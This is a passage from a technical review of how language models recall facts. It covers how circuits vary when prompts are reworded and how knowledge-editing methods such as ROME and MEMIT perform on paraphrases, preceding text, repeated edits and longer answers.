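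Rewording alone can change the circuit too. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied three tasks, including subject–verb agreement, in two small models. They found a circuit for each prompt and measured how many connections each pair of circuits shared. For agreement in the smallest GPT-2, the prompt templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none across groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit for a whole task, because a task has an unlimited number of templates.

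Some of this variation may come from the search method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits are unstable even when each component's effect is measured exactly, because the effects vary between prompts and researchers then apply a cut-off. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) describes a prompt for which the search found no faithful circuit, although circuits found from its paraphrases worked well on it. So the original prompt and its paraphrases could share a working circuit that the search on the original missed.

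Measuring how much rewording a prompt changes a circuit also requires measuring how much the circuit differs between two samples of the same wording. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes this comparison for prompts that ask a model to rate sentences. In one setting, the circuits for the original and reworded instructions shared 75% of their connections, compared with 65% to 70% for two halves of the original data. Renaming the labels changed the circuit more than rewording the instructions did.

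### What transfers in factual recall

The nearest equivalent for factual recall is adding irrelevant text to the prompt. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) did this with facts from the LRE dataset and five models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B. In its running example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score of "Berlin" by 1.1 points, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3.

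Kukreja and colleagues' measure of subject enrichment compares how strongly the MLP outputs at the subject support its own attributes and another subject's. It hardly changed when irrelevant text was added to the prompt. At the final position, however, some attention heads shifted part of their attention to the irrelevant text and contributed less to the right answer. Giving all the attention heads in the middle layers the outputs they had without the extra text restored 41% to 90% of the lost score. The claim about enrichment thus carried over to the new prompts, but the contributions of individual heads to extraction changed.

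In the same study, attention heads chosen on recall prompts also mattered in other tasks. Kukreja and colleagues used factual recall to pick about ten heads per model that irrelevant text disturbed. Stopping these heads from attending to such text in four other tasks recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy.

Most recall studies leave out prompts that the model gets wrong, which could make their circuits look more general than they are. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found that when a model attempted sums in words without the circuit it used for the same sums in digits, it almost always failed. If recall works similarly, keeping only correct answers removes most of the prompts where the model doesn't use the circuit. Models could also fail on sums in words while using the circuit, so using it doesn't guarantee a right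 answer.

### A test that crosses the factors

Studies of recall usually vary one thing at a time. A crossed design would vary the relation, the familiarity of the subject, the word order and the format together, and measure a component's effect in every combination. With two levels of each, there would be 16 combinations.

The two relations should apply to the same subjects, as a company's headquarters and its founder do, so that changing the relation doesn't also change the subjects. Each fact then needs four wordings:

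| | Subject first | Relation first |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Nintendo has its headquarters in the city of | The headquarters of Nintendo are in the city of |
| Question | Nintendo has its headquarters in which city? Answer: | In which city are the headquarters of Nintendo? Answer: |

Famous and obscure companies should have names with the same number of tokens, because longer names take more layers to assemble. It would also be best to run the experiment separately for each model, since the results may differ. Fouilhé and colleagues found that when the prompt contradicts a fact, models generally rely more on memory if the subject is frequently mentioned, but this effect disappeared in some sizes of Qwen3.

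Researchers would use half of the facts to choose the component and the smallest effect that counts, then measure the component's effect on the other half. They would swap subjects instead of adding noise, measure effects by logit difference, and patch in both directions to test whether the component is sufficient and whether it is necessary. They would also need to compare it with random components in each condition.

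The table below uses invented numbers to show what such a test might find. Each number is the share of the lost logit difference restored by the early MLP outputs at the last subject token.

| | Completion, subject first | Completion, relation first | Question, subject first | Question, relation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, famous company | 40% | 36% | 38% | 34% |
| Headquarters, obscure company | 32% | 28% | 30% | 26% |
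| Founder, famous company | 38% | 34% | 36% | 32% |
| Founder, obscure company | 30% | 26% | 28% | 0% |

These layers do nothing when a question names the relation first and asks for the founder of an obscure company, but the averages don't reveal this. The average over all 16 cells is 30.5%, which looks like good evidence that the layers matter for recall in general. The lowest average for a single factor is 25%, for obscure companies, and the averages for prompts with the relation first and for questions are 27% and 28%.

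Varying one factor at a time would also miss this cell. Starting from 40% in the top left cell, changing the relation lowers the result by 2 points, using an obscure company by 8, changing the word order by 4 and using the question format by 2. If these drops added up, the bottom right cell would be 40 − 2 − 8 − 4 − 2 = 24%. The gap between 24% and the actual 0% is an interaction, which only an experiment that includes that combination can find.

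The familiar cells don't need many prompts. If the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 points, 100 facts per cell give a standard error of 3 points, enough to tell 24% from 0%. Obscure subjects are harder because models rarely answer correctly about them. Cheang and colleagues measured 5% accuracy for the least popular group in Llama 3 8B, and at that rate, finding 100 correct answers would take about 2,000 prompts per cell. Researchers could also trace wrong answers, but they would have to report those separately, since an effect of zero might then mean only that the model was guessing.

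## Does an edit made with one prompt hold for other wordings and related facts?

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer for a chosen fact. For example, an edit might make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". If the edit holds beyond that prompt, the model should also answer "Rome" when asked which city the tower is in, mention Rome when it writes about the tower, and say that the tower is in Italy. ROME and MEMIT, the best-known editing methods, build directly on the standard account of recall, so their failures also test that account.

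### How ROME replaces one association

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues built to test their causal-tracing results, treats the second weight matrix in an MLP layer, *W*, as a store of key–value pairs. The key *k* is the vector that enters *W* at the last token of the subject, and the value *Wk* is what the layer adds to the residual stream there. ROME replaces one value in three steps:

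1. It runs the model on short random texts that end with "the Eiffel Tower" and averages the keys at the last token. The result is the edit key, *kₑ*. The relation plays no part in this step.
2. It searches for a new value, *vₑ*, that makes the model answer "Rome" to the editing prompt. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were.
3. It changes *W* so that *kₑ* produces *vₑ*:

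new *W* = *W* + (*vₑ* − *Wkₑ*) × (*C*⁻¹*kₑ*)ᵀ / (*kₑ*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*kₑ*)

*C* describes how keys vary across Wikipedia text, and it is there to protect the other associations in the layer. The formula adds a column multiplied by a row, which is a matrix of rank one. Multiplying the new *W* by any key *k* shows what the edit does on other prompts:

change in the layer's output = (*vₑ* − *Wkₑ*) × strength

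strength = (*kₑ*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*kₑ*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*kₑ*)

The edit always pushes the output in the same direction, and only the strength of the push depends on the prompt. The strength is 1 at the edit key. It should stay near 1 for a reworded question about the Eiffel Tower's city and be near 0 when the subject is the Louvre. It also stays near 1 when the prompt asks who designed the Eiffel Tower, because the key doesn't depend on the relation. Later layers then have to extract "Rome" when the prompt asks for the city, but not when it asks for the architect.

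### How MEMIT spreads the change

MEMIT, from the same group, can insert thousands of facts at once. In GPT-J, it changes MLP layers 3 to 8, the range that causal tracing suggested. It first finds a target vector for the last subject token after layer 8 that makes the model give the new answer. It then works upwards, and each layer *l* takes an equal part of the gap that remains:

part for layer *l* = (target vector − current vector) / (8 − *l* + 1)

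In MEMIT, layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 closes a fifth of what is left, and so on. The method recalculates the keys after each layer because every change affects the layers above. ROME makes the edit key produce exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT finds a compromise between the new associations and the old ones. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT as the representative method of this type.

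### What the standard scores measure

CounterFact's three main scores compare the probability of the new answer ("Rome") with that of the true one ("Paris"):

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable on the editing prompt.
- Generalization is the same share on paraphrases.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects, such as the Louvre, on which the true answer is still more probable.

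| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, one edit | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, ROME, one edit | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |
| GPT-J, ROME, 10,000 edits | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, 10,000 edits | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

These scores are lenient, since "Rome" has to rank above "Paris" but doesn't have to rank first. On zsRE, a question-answering dataset where the new answer must rank first, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports that MEMIT scores 96.7% on the edited prompts and 89.7% on paraphrases after 10,000 edits.

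CounterFact's test of generalization is also narrow. Each record has two paraphrases, which Meng and colleagues drew from the same ParaRel templates as the editing prompt. These are short statements for the model to complete, so a high score doesn't show that the edit holds for questions, instructions or conversations. The MEMIT paper, however, illustrates generalization with a question, "What is Michael Jordan's sport?"

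### Editing at a different token

Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every layer and several token positions in GPT-2 XL, and it worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers. In *Everything is Editable*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) found a large drop in performance when they moved the edit to the last token of the question. They used KEBench, which tests each edit on the original question and a paraphrase.

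| Method and position of the edit | Original question | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, last subject token | 77.9% | 68.4% |
| ROME, last token of the question | 44.1% | 23.6% |
| MEMIT, last subject token | 74.8% | 64.3% |
| MEMIT, last token of the question | 37.6% | 27.1% |

ROME kept 57% of its accuracy on the original questions but only 35% on the paraphrases. The standard account suggests that this is because the question's last token holds little information about the subject in the early and middle layers. A key taken from that token mostly reflects the wording, so a paraphrase produces a different key and the edit has a weaker effect.

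But an edit doesn't have to be made at the subject. UnKE, the method Deng and colleagues propose, also edits at the last token of the question, and it scored 94.3% on the original questions and 86.4% on the paraphrases. It changes a whole layer, including the attention weights, and trains the layer to leave the vectors of the question's other tokens unchanged. However, it does more damage to unrelated facts about the subject, on which its accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 96.8% for ROME.

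The best position for an edit also depends on the direction of attention. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied ROME to LLaDA-8B, a model whose tokens can attend to both earlier and later tokens. Edits at the first subject token, or at the average over the subject's tokens, took effect at least 97.5% of the time. In LLaDA, as in mT5's encoder, the first subject token has access to the whole name and the relation.

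### Text before the query

The tests above mostly start with a prompt about the edited fact, but in a conversation other text comes first. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) edited facts, for example changing Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, and put a sentence like "Who's in charge of developing the iPhone?" before the prompt "Tim Cook, who works for". The added sentences used words that Wikidata links to the subject, the old answer or the new answer.

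| Word in the preceding sentence is linked to | Rare word | Common word |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | 82.2% | 83.7% |
| The old answer | 72.7% | 88.0% |
| The new answer | 88.0% | 90.0% |

The figures are MEMIT's success rates, compared with 90.9% without any preceding text. Rare words linked to the old answer, which are the most specific reminders of it, caused the largest drop. When Park and colleagues also chose words for their similarity to the old answer, success fell to 69.1%. The sentences were somewhat artificial, with an average coherence of 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

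In the iPhone example, the model attended most to "iPhone", and the logit lens showed "Apple" rising in the later layers. The failure therefore seems to occur during attribute extraction, the step that irrelevant text disrupted in the experiments by Kukreja and colleagues.

MEMIT has little protection against distraction by preceding text because it searches for the new value using generic openings such as "The" and "Therefore". Park and colleagues' method, CoRE, puts the subject and the old and new answers before the editing prompt and penalises differences between the values it finds in different contexts. They report that it substantially narrows the gap between prompts with and without preceding text. The same sentence distracted models more when it came from the user than when it was part of the model's own earlier output.

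### Several facts about one subject

Suppose an editor changes both the team and the citizenship of LeBron James. The key for "James" is nearly the same in both edits because ROME and MEMIT calculate it without using the relation. Under ROME's formula, the second edit replaces the value from the first. The first edit lasts only if the new value happens to preserve it, because the penalty in ROME's search for that value protects the subject's general description but not earlier edits.

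Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, confirmed that edits to the same subject can interfere with one another. CounterFact has only 1.1 records per subject, so they built S²RKE, which averages 4.9, and tested six editing methods on three models. ROME, MEMIT and the related method PMET did much worse when all the edits concerned one subject than when each concerned a different one. The other three methods edited less well in general, but their results hardly changed. In GPT-J, the similarity between the keys for two facts about one subject was close to 1, and the second MEMIT edit often undid the first.

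Edits to different subjects also interfere with one another as they accumulate. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), successive ROME and MEMIT edits gradually erased earlier edits and damaged neighbouring facts. MEMIT lost about a third as many edits as ROME, although some of its edits failed from the start.

### Instructions

A later method, MEMIT-Merge, avoids the conflict by searching for a single value that fits all the new facts about a subject. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that models edited this way recalled the facts when prompted with the original statements but often failed when prompted with a question or an instruction.

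Rewording a fact barely changed the subject's key. In Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine similarity between keys for the statement, question and instruction forms of a fact was 0.88 to 0.92, compared with about 0.04 between different subjects. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure of edits on reworded prompts to *C*⁻¹ in the update formula, which magnifies differences in directions where keys rarely vary.

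As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose each key has two numbers, and keys vary 100 times less in the second than in the first, so the diagonal of *C* is 1 and 0.01. The edit key is (1, 0.2) and the instruction's key is (1, 0.05), so their cosine similarity is 0.99.

strength with *C* = (1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.05 / 0.01) / (1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.01) = 2 / 5 = 0.40

strength without *C* = (1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.05) / (1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 1.01 / 1.04 = 0.97

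The two keys are almost identical, but the instruction receives only 40% of the edit. MEMIT's formula uses *C* in the same way.

Liu and colleagues measured how far rewording moved the edit's contribution. The average shift was 26.1 with *C* and 17.4 when they replaced *C* with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. They also measured how much random noise they could add to the new value before the model lost the answer. The limit was about 92.9 for a single edited fact and 23.3 for several facts about one subject. They conclude that edits fail on instructions because the average shift with *C* (26.1) exceeds the noise limit for several facts (23.3).

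The measurements support a role for *C*, but the paper's proof doesn't, because it assumes that the shift between wordings has no overlap with the edit keys after rescaling by *C*⁻¹. In that case, the strength would be the same for both wordings and the edit would carry over perfectly. The comparison of 26.1 with 23.3 is also loose, because random noise might disrupt a value more or less than a shift in one particular direction.

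The paper's own method, RoSE, drops *C* and searches for the new value using several wordings at once. The table shows results for instruction-style queries on S²RKE and F1 scores on LoCoMo-Edit, a test of questions about facts from long conversations. Each cell gives the result for Qwen2.5 7B, then Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Conversation questions (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
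| Unedited | 26.0 / 22.4 | 38.7 / 41.2 | 11.3 / 9.4 |
| MEMIT | 50.5 / 35.9 | 44.7 / 44.4 | 13.8 / 10.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 63.8 / 34.3 | 49.6 / 44.1 | 8.8 / 9.5 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 / 75.1 | 52.8 / 58.5 | 15.9 / 14.4 |
| RoSE | 86.7 / 87.3 | 63.8 / 66.9 | 21.9 / 24.5 |

RoSE scores highest of these methods in every column, but the unedited models already pass about 40% of the paraphrase tests, so RoSE's gain on those tests is about 25 points. Every method still scores low on the conversation tests. RoSE also needs all the new facts about a subject at once, so adding one later means redoing the edit.

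### Reversed queries and implied facts

ROME and MEMIT edit facts in one direction only. Meng and colleagues note that changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits. This follows from the strength formula. After an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the prompt "The most famous tower in Rome is the" contains no token whose key resembles the Eiffel Tower's, so the edit's strength is low and it has almost no effect. Low strength is also what keeps the edit from moving the Louvre.

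An edit can fail to carry over to implied facts for two reasons. The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" contains the key and triggers the edit strongly, but ROME chose the value to produce "Rome", and later layers may not extract "Italy" from it. A question about the landmarks of Paris doesn't contain the key, so the model can still list the tower.

An edit can affect more than the requested fact. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL made up related details, writing that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine.

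Early benchmarks systematically tested the implications of edits. According to Park and colleagues, RippleEdits (Cohen and colleagues, 2023) checks whether a model updates related facts that an edit has made inconsistent, and MQuAKE (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) asks questions that combine several edited facts. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) generates questions from logical rules to check whether a model edited with ROME also accepts what follows from the new fact. On LoCoMo-Edit questions that require combining facts, RoSE scored 23.5 in Qwen and 28.7 in Llama, compared with 13.7 and 12.8 for the unedited models.

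### Next-token scores and generated text

An edited model can do well on the probability tests and still generate poor text. In the MEMIT paper's test with 10,000 edits, ordinary finetuning of GPT-J reached 99.4% efficacy, but its fluency score fell from 622 to 294 because the text became repetitive. MEMIT kept a score of 620. When 15 volunteers compared texts generated after single edits, they chose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as a finetuning method's text, but found it somewhat less fluent.

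Longer answers are harder to edit into a model. Deng and colleagues built UnKEBench, in which each edit teaches the model a free-text answer. They measured word overlap between the model's answer and the target text (Rouge-L), and the model's accuracy on smaller questions about the details. The table shows results for the chat version of Llama 2 7B.

| Method | Overlap, original question | Overlap, paraphrase | Detail questions |
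|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 45.1 | 39.1 | 24.4 |
| MEMIT | 41.0 | 38.8 | 26.4 |
| LoRA finetuning | 85.1 | 85.3 | 34.5 |
| UnKE | 98.7 | 77.7 | 42.5 |
| Text placed in the prompt | 39.4 | 35.8 | 94.6 |

After an UnKE edit, the model reproduced the target text almost word for word but answered fewer than half of the questions about its details. The unedited model answered nearly all of them when the text was in its prompt. This resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which could recite biographies but not answer questions about them. A fact's position in the text may also matter. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026), edited models did worse on facts that came later in the text, as Zhang and colleagues found for facts late in a biography.

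Scores that measure similarity of meaning can make these methods look better than they are, because an unedited model can already score well above zero. *AnyEdit* (2025) reports that on one set of long answers, ROME raised the unedited model's score from 64.0 to 72.9 for the original questions, but only from 40.2 to 43.6 for the paraphrases.

### Which relations and subjects are hard to edit

The MEMIT paper reports separate results for the 27 CounterFact relations with at least 300 cases. MEMIT had the highest overall score on all of them, but every method had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays. For that relation and for product ownership, MEMIT had to trade off generalization and specificity. An athlete's sport is one of the relations that a linear map reads out best, so a fact that is easy to read out isn't necessarily easy to edit. Editing two relations together gave scores close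 to the average of the scores from editing each alone.

The effect of a subject's popularity is much less clear, because none of the scores above separate famous subjects from obscure ones. In a few examples from *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (2023), ROME produced sensible text when either the subject or the new answer was familiar to the model, but failed when neither was. An obscure name might lack a distinctive key, or the model might lack a useful value for an unfamiliar answer, and these examples don't show which explanation is right.

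### What an edit shows about storage

Hase and colleagues showed that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit. Deng and colleagues found that MEMIT worked about equally well whichever five neighbouring layers it changed, and concluded that models store facts throughout the network. But they would have seen the same result if a fact were stored in only one place and an edit elsewhere could override it.

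In the UnKE experiments, changing only the MLP weights of layer 7 gave a similarity score of 95.4 on the original questions, changing only the attention weights gave 92.7, and changing both gave 99.6. So either component can store a new answer, but this doesn't show that either stored the old one.

A failed edit can also have more than one explanation. When a sentence mentioning the iPhone makes an edited model answer "Apple" for Tim Cook again, other layers may still be adding "Apple" at "Cook". This is plausible because Hochman and colleagues often found a second route for enriching a subject. But "iPhone" could also make "Apple" more likely on its own, even if the edit had fully removed the old fact about Tim Cook. To separate these explanations, researchers could put the same sentence before the name of an invented employee. If "Apple" became more likely by the same amount, the sentence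 would be enough to explain the failure. If the increase were larger for Tim Cook, blocking attention to "Cook" and to "iPhone" in turn would show which position supplied the difference.
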